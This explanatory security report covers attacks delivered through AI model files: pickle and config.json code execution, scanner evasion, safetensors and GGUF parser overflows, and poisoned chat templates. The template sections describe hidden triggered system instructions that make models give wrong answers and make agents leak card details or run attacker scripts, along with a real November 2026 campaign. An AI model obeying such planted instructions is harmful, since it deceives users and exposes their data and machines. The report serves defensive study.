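On 4 June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's repository run code even when trust_remote_code was "False". The attack didn't use a pickle. According to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, three parts of the library combined to cause it:

1. When Transformers read config.json, it copied every field into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use.
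2. One internal setting chose the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates words to each other. The library's developers had protected the public version of this setting but not the internal one.
3. If that setting looked like the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded a Python package from there and imported it. Hugging Face had added this feature in 2025 so that users could get faster attention code.

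One line in a settings file could therefore make the victim's computer fetch and run a program. The model then loaded normally, with no warning.

The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range, from 4.56.0 up to 5.3.0, is more convincing because the company identified the change that introduced the faulty path in August 2025. The attack worked only if the victim had installed the optional "kernels" package.

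Because of that condition, the number of exposed computers must have been far below Pluto's figure of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, which SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeats. People and automated systems downloaded the kernels package about 1.7 million times over the same period. Many of those downloads were probably for servers with expensive graphics processors, which are valuable targets. Pluto reports no real attack that used the flaw.

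Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March, nine days after Pluto's report. The library now ignores the dangerous internal fields and requires trust_remote_code for any attention package from outside Hugging Face's own collection. But the release notes mentioned the security problem only in passing, and the CVE entry did not appear until 24 May. By then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted fields, as a LangSec recogniser would use, to a list of forbidden ones, because a new internal setting could create the same problem again.

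Other flaws in the same safeguard soon came to light:

- GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), a database entry published on 3 June, describes a type of image model whose config.json could override the user's choice of "False".
- Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in another Hugging Face library in July. They let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.
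- CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) warned in September that one part of Transformers saved a repository's Python code before asking for consent. The library didn't run the code without permission, but the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused, and a later load might use it.

An option like trust_remote_code protects users only if every path to running code checks it. The Transformers library supports hundreds of kinds of models and keeps gaining features, so its developers have many paths to review.

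### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch introduced an option called weights_only in 2022. With it on, PyTorch still runs the pickle program, but the GLOBAL instruction can import only functions and classes from a short list that PyTorch's developers consider safe. If a pickle contains an instruction to import the function that runs operating system commands, loading stops with an error.

PyTorch left restricted loading off by default for about two years because turning it on would have broken existing models. Version 2.6 made it the default. To test how much the change would disrupt, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles, and were able to examine 1,426 of them. In 219, or 15.4%, at least one model needed something that wasn't on PyTorch's allowlist. People downloaded these 219 repositories nearly 80 million times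 in a month.

A user can add functions to the list, but has to judge whether each one is safe. Some library developers have turned the restriction off for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function, so PyTorch's safer default doesn't protect people who load models with Flair.

In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run code even with weights_only turned on. Pluto Security explains that the file reached a nearby code path that the option did not control. The flaw affected versions before 2.6, so it put even users who had followed security advice and turned the option on themselves at risk. It was a programming error in one loader, and PyTorch could fix it without changing the list of allowed functions. Allowing only named functions is still much safer than unrestricted pickle.

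### PickleBall

PyTorch's list of allowed functions has to suit every library, so it leaves out functions that only one library needs. PickleBall, the tool Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library.

PickleBall starts from the library's source code and the class, or type of object, that a model should turn into. If the class has a special method for rebuilding itself, PickleBall records the function the method names. Otherwise it records the class itself and examines the types of data the class contains, repeating the process for each new type until none are left. The result is a list of things a pickle may import and a much shorter list of things it may call. For Flair, the lists had 1,186 and 62 entries.

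Python lets programs attach new data to an object at any time, so this analysis can miss something a genuine model needs. When a pickle imports an item that isn't listed, PickleBall therefore replaces it with a harmless stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use the stand-in. Many models contain leftovers from training, such as details of the training method, that aren't needed to run the model.

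The PickleBall paper tested its tool on 336 models. Of these, 252 were presumed harmless and came from Hugging Face, covering 16 libraries. The other 84 were malicious. Earlier studies had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. The paper compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loading and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, out of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, out of 252 |
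|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and they gave the same results as with ordinary pickle. PyTorch's option loaded 62.3%. Both blocked every malicious model. PickleBall added less than 3% to loading time on average. It usually took about 14 seconds to produce a library's lists, and it has to do this again only when the library changes.

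The 79.8% depends heavily on which models the team chose. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, account for 44 of the 51 failures, mostly because their pickles refer to the same code by inconsistent names. Engineers could probably fix that. PickleBall also did worse than PyTorch's option on one speech library, where a model loaded another pickle while running. The team had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

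The perfect score against malicious models is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of them came from scanner searches, and they called obviously dangerous functions that no sensible list of permitted functions would include. A more skilled attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, as in return-oriented programming. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on a restricted loader for models, but they did not claim that one was impossible. An attacker would still have only about 60 functions to call, far fewer than the whole of Python offers.

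### Why scanners miss malicious pickles

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the pickles people upload and displays warnings next to suspicious files. Most scanners read the pickle without running it and compare the functions it names with a list of dangerous ones. A pickle is fairly easy to read because it has no loops or branches, but it is hard to know what each named function can do. Python and its add-on libraries contain a huge number of functions, and one that looks harmless may call a dangerous one or load another file.

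Of ModelScan's nine misses, five used functions that its list did not include and three loaded another file. ModelTracer instead watches what a model does as it loads. It looked for new programs, network connections and changes to file permissions, so it missed models that read or wrote private files. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marked a popular Flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and Flair's source code, which few users would do, to satisfy themselves that it was harmless.

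*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2026), by Liu, Meng and colleagues, likewise finds that attackers can bypass scanners because the scanners' developers don't know all the ways to poison a model.

Parser differentials, where programs interpret the same file differently, are another weakness. Pickle has no official specification, and Python itself comes with three programs that read it: a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C, and a disassembler that lists a pickle's instructions without running them. Applegate and Kellas wrote in *PickleFuzzer*, a 2026 LangSec workshop paper, that all the public scanners they knew of relied on the disassembler. If the disassembler can't read a file that a loader accepts, a scanner may miss malicious code that runs when the file is loaded.

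Applegate and Kellas searched for such disagreements by fuzzing. No specification defined the right answer, so they compared the three programs with each other. Their tool generated valid pickles of up to about 20 instructions and gave each one to all three programs. It replaced the functions a pickle might import with harmless ones, so the tests couldn't affect each other. It then checked whether any program reported an error when another didn't, and whether the two loaders ended with the same data in memory.

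The tool found 13 differences in a week-long run, all within the first six minutes. A shorter run that allowed much larger values found one more. The C loader disagreed with the other two programs in nine of the 14 cases, the disassembler did in four, and the Python loader did in one. Applegate and Kellas judged four of the differences critical because an attacker could use them to get a malicious pickle past a scanner. They built a working example, reported the problem and received a $750 reward. By the time they published the paper, Python's developers had fixed three of the four.

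An experienced researcher who read the same code for about 60 hours also found 14 differences, 10 of which matched the tool's. The four the tool missed depended on very large numbers or on an exact relationship between sizes. Fuzzing was therefore good at finding simple differences quickly, but it can't show that none remain. Cisco built a different pickle fuzzer and found similar problems in three widely used scanners.

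Attackers had already found this kind of weakness. Applegate and Kellas cite malicious models discovered on Hugging Face in early 2025 that made scanners fail with an error but still ran when loaded. Scanners could stop this trick by treating every file they can't fully read as dangerous, but they would raise more false alarms. Having the scanner and the loader share one parser, as LangSec usually advises, would remove the disagreements between them. Neither measure would help with dangerous functions missing from the scanner's list.

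Scanning can still catch careless attackers, and ModelScan detected 75 of the 84 malicious models. But a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe, because an attacker can test it against public scanners before uploading it.

Some defences don't require anyone to judge what a pickle will do. Made of Bugs suggests that programs accept only pickles whose cryptographic fingerprints are on an approved list. A company would then have to examine each model once, as it should with any outside software, and an attacker couldn't replace the file later. Pluto recommends loading models in a sandbox that has no passwords, keys or network access. This limits the damage from malicious pickles, Python code in repositories and flaws in options such as trust_remote_code.

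### How common the files and the attacks are

Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face ten times between January 2023 and March 2025, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identifying each model's format by its file extension. In the last survey, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model.

People downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times in a month, up from about 500 million two years earlier, according to Applegate and Kellas. Hugging Face grew quickly over the same period, so this doesn't mean that pickle was gaining on other formats. The 2.1 billion figure also overstates how often people load pickles. About 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered the model in safetensors, a data-only format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a replacement, so software could load the safer copy. Repositories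 that offered only pickles had more than 400 million downloads a month, which better indicates how many people had no alternative.

Other estimates of pickle's share of open models vary widely. Applegate and Kellas cite a figure of 80% in 2023, while earlier studies of Hugging Face found between 41% and 55%. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights in the safer safetensors format, but some people who adapted these models added a pickle file containing their training settings.

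Malicious uploads are much harder to count. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. They also cited a study that found the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year. Both findings depend on what scanners can detect, and scanners have focused on pickle. Scanners also miss some malicious files, flag some harmless ones, and may count researchers' demonstrations as attacks.

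A few popular malicious uploads can also matter more than the total number. In spring 2026, a malicious Hugging Face repository called "privacy-filter" reached the top of the site's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto Security. It contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and keys. Victims had to run a script from the repository themselves, so the download count doesn't show how many computers the program infected.

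## Safetensors, GGUF and what a data-only model file still carries

Safetensors, Hugging Face's data-only replacement for pickle, holds tables of numbers, a description of each table and optional notes. People who run models on their own computers often use another format, GGUF. It also stores data instead of Python objects, but a GGUF file usually includes one small program, the chat template.

### A safetensors file byte by byte

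Programmers call a table of numbers a tensor, however many dimensions it has. Suppose a model had only one tensor, named "w", with two rows and two columns of 32-bit numbers. Following the description in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the whole file would take up 81 bytes:

| Position in the file | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 8 bytes | The length of the header, here 57 |
| 8 to 64 | 57 bytes | The header, written in JSON |
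| 65 to 80 | 16 bytes | The four numbers, row by row |

The header would look like this:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

"F32" means that each number is a 32-bit floating-point number, so four of them need 16 bytes. The two offsets count from the start of the numbers, not the file, and the second is the position just after the tensor. The tensor "w" therefore fills bytes 0 to 15, and a second tensor would have to begin at 16. The header can also contain notes, but these must be plain text.

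A program can read a safetensors file's short header first and then load only the tensors it needs. For BLOOM, a large language model, this helped cut the time to load the weights onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. But a safetensors file can't describe how to build the model. The user's software must already have that information or read it from other files, so a repository with safetensors weights can still have a dangerous config.json.

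### What the loader checks

According to Hugging Face's description and the error types in the source code on docs.rs, the loader accepts a file only if it passes these checks:

1. The first 8 bytes give a header length of no more than 100 million bytes, and a header of that length fits in the file.
2. The header is valid JSON and begins with an opening brace.
3. The first tensor starts at 0, and each later one starts exactly where the one before it ended.
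4. Each tensor's dimensions, multiplied together and then by the bytes per number, match the space between its offsets, and the multiplication doesn't overflow.
5. The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

In the example, 2 × 2 × 4 is 16, which matches the offsets, and the file ends 16 bytes after the header. Adding a single byte to the end would make the loader reject the file.

These checks are close to what LangSec's supporters mean by a recogniser. The loader compares the sizes with one another before the rest of the program uses any of the numbers. It is also short. Hugging Face put its library at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for the software that reads H5, the older Keras format. But the loader doesn't check the numbers themselves, which may include infinity or "not a number".

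### The 2023 review

The overflow check and the rule about the end of the file date from 2023. That March, two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the library for three AI organisations, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity. The only one that directly let an attacker run code concerned a script for converting PyTorch's pickle files.

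One finding was a familiar integer overflow. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns has 2⁶⁴ numbers, a count that wraps round to 0 in 64 bits, so the old check would have accepted the tensor even if the file held no data for it. The library is written in Rust, so trying to read the missing numbers would only have stopped the program.

The old loader also ignored anything after the last tensor, so an attacker could build polyglots, files that are valid in two formats. If a Keras model was appended to a safetensors model, one program would load the safetensors model while another loaded the Keras one. To demonstrate this, Dahlgren and colleagues made their PDF report a valid ZIP archive too, with four such polyglots inside.

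JSON caused a similar problem. Its standards don't specify what a parser should do if the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's parser rejects the file, Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, and a popular parser for the Go language keeps the first. Two independent safetensors loaders could therefore read different weights from the same file. The consultants recommended replacing JSON with a simple binary header, defined precisely enough that tools could generate parsers from it. They also wanted a signature at the start of the file and a version number.

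The library's tests ran more than 87% of its lines of code but seldom checked how it handled malformed files, the case that matters most in an attack.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. It made the loader reject extra data and overflowing sizes, and added tests with bad input. The tenth finding concerned empty tensors, which Hugging Face banned at first, then allowed again because PyTorch produces them.

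"Resolved" sometimes meant only that Hugging Face had documented the problem. The format still uses JSON, and its description forbids duplicate names but notes that some parsers may not enforce the rule. The remedy for the conversion script was a warning and a request for confirmation. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the security company HiddenLayer later showed, in February 2024, that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service, because the service had to load the old file before it could write the safe one.

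### How developers moved to safetensors

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the three organisations would move towards making safetensors the standard way to save models. To study how existing projects responded, Casey and colleagues examined 4,889 changes to model files in 1,032 Hugging Face repositories. These repositories were older than the format, and their owners had changed them in 2024. Only 418 of the changes added a safetensors file, and in 95.7% of those cases the owner had accepted a copy made by Hugging Face's conversion tool.

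Anyone could ask the tool to convert any public model, and it then offered the converted copy to the repository's owner. It did this for 35,094 repositories. Owners accepted 13.9% of the offers and left 83.5% open. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers distrusted the tool or the format, and some complained that converted files failed to load or gave worse results. Many owners may also have stopped maintaining old models. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

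Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files as well. This avoids breaking older software, but anyone whose software still loads the old file gets no protection. One developer wrote that the point of switching was faster loading more than precaution.

The study ends in August 2024 and leaves out models created after safetensors appeared, so it probably understates how widely people use the format. Later download counts from Kellas and colleagues also suggest this.

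### GGUF puts a whole model in one file

GGUF is a file format from the llama.cpp project, which makes a program for running language models on ordinary computers. People mostly use GGUF for quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, gives the order of the parts:

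1. A short header.
2. A metadata table, with settings such as the model's design, its vocabulary and its chat template.
3. A tensor table, which describes each tensor and where to find it.
4. Padding, so that the weights begin at a round position.
5. The weights.

Wrong numbers in the first three parts have caused memory errors in the software that reads them, as the next section explains.

A safetensors repository keeps the settings, vocabulary and template in separate files beside the weights. GGUF puts everything in one file, so users can download it and start chatting without working out which other files they need. But this also puts the template inside a file of several gigabytes that few people will ever open in a text editor.

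Most model makers publish only full-size weights, and volunteers produce many of the GGUF versions. A user who trusts the original company may therefore be running a file made by a stranger. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. It found no signatures or build records that would show whether a volunteer had changed anything besides the number of bits per weight.

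GGUF loaders also ignore whatever comes after the weights. The tensor table lists where each tensor is, and the engine reads only those places. An extra 10 megabytes at the end of the file would not change the model's answers or produce a warning. The safetensors loader did the same until Hugging Face changed it in 2023.

### A program that writes the model's input

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text rather than a list of messages. Special markers in the text show where each message begins and whether it comes from the user, the model or the system (whoever set the model up). Each family of models learned different markers in training, and a model given the wrong ones performs worse or fails to answer properly.

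The chat template turns the list of messages into that text. It is usually a program in Jinja2, a language that fills in documents using conditions, loops and operations on text. A simple template puts the right markers around each message. Longer ones also describe the tools the model may use or switch its step-by-step reasoning on and off. The engine runs the template before every reply.

A chat template is therefore a case of built-in execution. Like a font's charstring, it is a program written in a restricted language. An attacker can misuse it in two different ways.

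One attack is to escape from the template engine. Jinja2 is a Python template engine, so a template that runs without restrictions can reach Python's functions and, through them, the operating system. In llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, loading a model with a malicious template could run an attacker's code until a fix for CVE-2024-34359 in May 2024. The remedy is to put a sandbox around the template engine. Engines written in C++ usually have no Python behind the template, according to Düzgün, so the familiar escape tricks don't work on them.

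The other attack works inside the sandbox. Templates exist to add text to what the model reads, so a malicious one can add an instruction. The user doesn't see the instruction in the chat window, and the model receives it as a system message, which it has been trained to obey. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the template does only what the language allows. In Poll's terms, this is closer to a forwarding flaw than to a parser flaw.

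Safetensors repositories are open to the same attack because their models also need templates. But in these repositories, the template is a separate text file that visitors can read on the website.

### How well hidden instructions work

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025 and warned that attackers could make a repository show a clean template online. *Inference-Time Backdoors*, by researchers at Pillar and Fujitsu, measured the attack the following year. Each poisoned template added a hidden instruction if the user's latest message contained a trigger, an ordinary phrase such as a request for a precise answer. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template.

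The team tested 18 models from seven families (Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Aya), with one billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with a clean or poisoned template and with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

| Family | Correct, clean template | Correct, poisoned template and trigger |
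|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of all models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average when only the poisoned template or only the trigger was present. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model gave "doctor" instead of "priest" as the career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him.

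Another instruction told models to include a web address chosen by the attacker in their replies. They included it about 90% of the time when told to show it, 81% when told to hide it in the reply's formatting and 67% when told to encode it. They never included it without the trigger.

Three of the models also ran on all four engines in the study, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average from those on llama.cpp. This is expected, since each engine runs the same template and gives the model the same text. Parser flaws, by contrast, usually affect one engine or the programs that share its code.

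The consequences are worse if the model controls an agent, a program that can use tools such as a browser. In one demonstration, an agent shopping on a mock website reached the payment page and sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server. It then completed the purchase as usual. The agent leaked the details in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it, but there were too few trials to give a reliable rate.

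Larger tests used two benchmarks for attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most cases where the attack failed on Qwen, the model focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't show that it resisted the instruction.

The abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that the attack got past every defence the benchmarks offered. One defence cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% on the second benchmark, but also left the agent unable to complete any of its normal tasks. The other defences barely helped, because they scan incoming messages and documents for instructions, and the template adds its text elsewhere.

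The models followed a system message, as their makers intended. The same mechanism can also improve safety. When the researchers put safety instructions in both the template and the normal system message, models refused 12.5% more malicious requests on average and still answered all the harmless ones.

Someone who publishes a model could also train bad behaviour into its weights. Changing the template takes far less work and is more predictable, since it needs fewer than ten lines and no training. It is also easier to detect, because a person can read a template but can't find a hidden purpose by reading billions of numbers.

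### Why a hidden program needs help

Attackers can also hide an ordinary malicious program in a model's weights. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites as the origin of the idea, put malware in their low bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 23 fraction bits, and changing the last eight alters an ordinary weight by less than 0.004%, which rarely affects how the model performs. At one byte per weight, a model with 100 million such weights could hide up to 100 megabytes. The safetensors loader would accept the file because every tensor would still have the right size.

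A program hidden this way does nothing by itself. The engine copies the weights into memory and multiplies them, but never runs them as code. It doesn't even read bytes after the last tensor in a GGUF file. Something or someone else has to find the bytes, reassemble them and run them, such as malware already on the computer, code that gets in through a parser flaw, or a person persuaded to do it.

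Hiding a program in a model file delivers malware but does not run it. This is still useful to an attacker who has another way to run the program, because the victim wanted the file and scanners may not inspect it closely.

### The campaign of November 2026

In November 2026 somebody combined the two techniques in a real attack. Düzgün reported on the security site Malspark on 27 November that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

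| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | What the template tried to bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The user runs a command printed in the model's reply |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An AI agent downloads and runs a script |

All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning someone had altered them to refuse fewer requests. People who want such a model usually can't get it from the original company, so they have to trust whoever made the changes.

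ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a new account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to appear. The other two received working models on 22 and 24 November. Each model file had a Windows program of about 11 megabytes after the weights, compressed in one of the files. The chat templates were clean at that point, so inspecting them alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

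On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a particular command. If the user copied the command into the Windows command line and ran it, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Downloading the model, loading it and chatting with it did not start the program.

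This resembles the Word documents that contained a request to click "Enable Content", but here the request appeared in an answer from a model the user had chosen to consult. If the user had asked how to do something on a computer, a command in the answer might not look strange.

The hidden program was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer from a distance. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it could steal passwords saved in browsers, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. People who downloaded the models before 26 November have the trojan on their disks but not the template that prompts them to start it.

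The template in the timdedid models inserted a false system instruction if the user's message contained a phrase common in everyday questions. It was an instruction for any agent with command-line access to fetch a script and run it. The models contained no hidden program, so the attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent was allowed to carry it out. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

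The title of Düzgün's report refers to the 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün concedes in the text that downloads are not people. One person or automated system may download a file several times, and many who downloaded one will never have run the command. KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. Düzgün also wrote gguf-radar, the free tool that the report recommends for finding such files, and so had a reason to stress the danger. But Düzgün is not the only source for the main facts. KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model in Ollama's model library, and its cryptographic fingerprint matched the one in the report.

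Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). By then the count had risen to 2,807. On 29 November the Ollama copy was still available and showed 173 downloads.

Five repositories are a tiny share of the 226,310 on Hugging Face that contained GGUF files at the time of the scan. But the scan may have missed templates that its author didn't know how to recognise, and a template with a subtler instruction would be harder to identify than one that prints a command.

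### Checking templates and trailing bytes

Hugging Face's scanners had little chance of catching these models. Düzgün found that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag them, and KIberblick points out that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes for malware, which excludes most sizable GGUF models. *Inference-Time Backdoors* reports that poisoned models uploaded by its own researchers also passed every scan. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, but neither promised a fix at the time.

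Extra data after the weights is the easier problem. An engine can use the tensor table to find where the weights end and refuse any file that continues past that point, as the safetensors loader does. Some harmless files may also contain extra data, so developers would need to check how many do before enforcing this rule. Instead of refusing the file, gguf-radar writes a clean copy with the same weights.

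Templates are harder, because an engine can't simply refuse them. A scanner can look for suspicious combinations, such as a test for a particular phrase in the user's message followed by a new system instruction. The researchers say this would have caught their poisoned files, but that an attacker who expected the scanner could disguise the template. A user can instead compare the template with the one the original company published, but this produces false alarms when a firm has customised its template for good reasons.

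A list of approved templates might work better. The 1.8 million GGUF files counted in April contained only 3,130 different chat templates, few enough for people to review. An engine could run any template on the list and ask the user before running any other, much as Made of Bugs suggests for pickles. Some engines already let users replace the template in the file with one they have reviewed. Anyone who relies on a review also needs to record the file's fingerprint, since Mir2k changed its templates days after publishing the models.

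## Inference engines as parsers of untrusted files

An inference engine reads a model file's counts, names and dimensions before running the model, so loading a malformed file can be enough to attack the engine. Sen, Longoria and Liu (2026) studied 60 security flaws in four popular programs for running models and presented the study at WOOT, a conference on attack techniques. Two of the programs, llama.cpp and vLLM, do the model's calculations. The other two, Ollama and LocalAI, mainly download and manage models and hand the calculations to an engine such as llama.cpp, but they also read model files themselves.

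### From file to running model

The study's paper, *LIMA*, divides the loading of a GGUF file into stages. At every stage, the engine relies on numbers that the file's author chose.

| Stage | What the engine does | Values from the file | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Reads how many metadata entries and tensors follow | Both counts | Integer overflow, crash |
| Metadata | Reads the settings and vocabulary | Length and type of each entry, number of items in each list | Access outside a block of memory, crash |
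| Tensor table | Reads each tensor's description | Name length, dimensions, type of number, position | Access outside a block, crash |
| Sizes | Calculates how much memory to reserve | The counts, dimensions and types | Integer overflow |
| Memory | Reserves it | Dimensions and types | Block too small, crash |
| Runtime | Sets up the structures the model needs | Metadata, tensor names and types | Logic errors, access outside a block |
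| Weights | Copies or maps the numbers into memory | Position and size of each tensor | Access outside a block, division by zero |

A single string in a GGUF file could let an attacker overwrite memory. GGUF stores an 8-byte length before each string, and an early version of llama.cpp's parser added 1 to that length and allocated that many bytes. Databricks found that if the length was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible, adding 1 wrapped it round to 0. The allocator then returned its smallest block, and the parser tried to read 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into it. The read stopped at the end of the file, so the attacker could control how much memory was overwritten by changing the file's length.

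At the last stage, engines often map the weights instead of copying them. The operating system makes the file appear to be in memory and fetches each part from the disk when the engine first uses it. This lets a large model start quickly, but the engine has to find each tensor using a position given in the file. Unless it checks that the tensor's position plus its size does not exceed the file's length, it may read memory outside the file.

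Scanners on model-sharing sites look for dangerous code and known malware, so they do little to catch a file whose only flaw is an absurd dimension.

### A tensor of 18 exabytes

In March 2026 llama.cpp's developers disclosed CVE-2026-33298, an integer overflow in the function that calculates how many bytes a tensor needs. Their advisory, *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), gives the example of a tensor with dimensions of 1,024, 1,024 and 2⁴² + 1, in which each number takes 4 bytes.

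The function starts with the 4 bytes of one number. For each dimension, it then adds the distance in memory from the first position to the last:

| Dimension | Steps from first to last | Bytes per step | Bytes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 4 | 4,092 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 4,096 | 4,190,208 |
| 2⁴² + 1 | 2⁴² | 2²² | 2⁶⁴, which wraps round to 0 |

Adding the first 4 bytes brings the computed total to 4,194,304 bytes, or about 4 megabytes. The true size is 2⁶⁴ bytes larger, about 18 exabytes. Any code that later relies on the tensor's dimensions will access memory far past the end of the 4-megabyte block.

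The loader did have a check, but it tested how many numbers the tensor held, not how many bytes they took up. The example has 2⁶² + 2²⁰ numbers, which is less than the limit of 2⁶³ − 1, so it passed. The advisory suggests rejecting a tensor if

number of elements > (2⁶⁴ − 1) ÷ bytes per element.

For 4-byte numbers, the right-hand side rounds down to 2⁶² − 1, and the example exceeds it by about a million. Dividing the limit avoids Stagefright's mistake of checking a number that had already wrapped around. The loader must also check the earlier multiplication of the dimensions for overflow in the same way. Since its 2023 review, Safetensors has refused sizes that overflow.

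Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists b7824 as the first fixed build. The advisory says an attacker might be able to run code, but it describes only a crash. As with FORCEDENTRY, an exploit would need the memory write to stop early.

Similar mistakes had turned up in this parser before. In addition to the problem with text lengths, Databricks reported in 2024 that the parser multiplied the number of tensors by the size of a record without checking the result. In *CVE-2024-21825*, Cisco's Talos threat researchers described an overflow in how the parser read lists and text, and warned that a crafted file could lead to code execution. A GitHub advisory traced a 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-53630, to the running total of all the tensors' sizes. Most of the fixes that Sen and colleagues examined added a single bounds check or maximum size. These fixes took little work, but checking one calculation does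 not protect the others.

One program may also lack a limit that another program enforces when reading the same format. *Security Advisory* (2026), an anonymous post on oss-security, claims that llama.cpp's C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions but the project's Python reader has no such limit. Nobody appears to have confirmed this. If it is right, a file that the engine would reject could still exhaust the resources of a tool used to inspect or convert it.

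### The 60 flaws in the LIMA study

Sen and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database for the four programs' names and checked each result by hand. They labelled the 60 flaws independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and reproduced 58. Public demonstrations existed for 36 of the flaws, so they wrote their own for the other 24. Forty-one of the 60 have an official severity rating of high or critical.

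| Type of flaw | llama.cpp | vLLM | Ollama | LocalAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | 12 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Unsafe deserialisation between processes | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Exposed network services | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Poorly checked requests | 0 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Shared caches that leak or mix up data | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Web interface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
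| Total | 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 60 |

The 25 flaws in the first row make up the study's headline figure of 42%. In three of them, a model's template or pickle ran code. Another four were in how Ollama fetches models from an online registry, and one of those could let an attacker delete files. In the other 18, or 30% of all the flaws in the study, the program misread the numbers in a GGUF file. Eleven of these were memory errors in llama.cpp and seven were crashes in Ollama.

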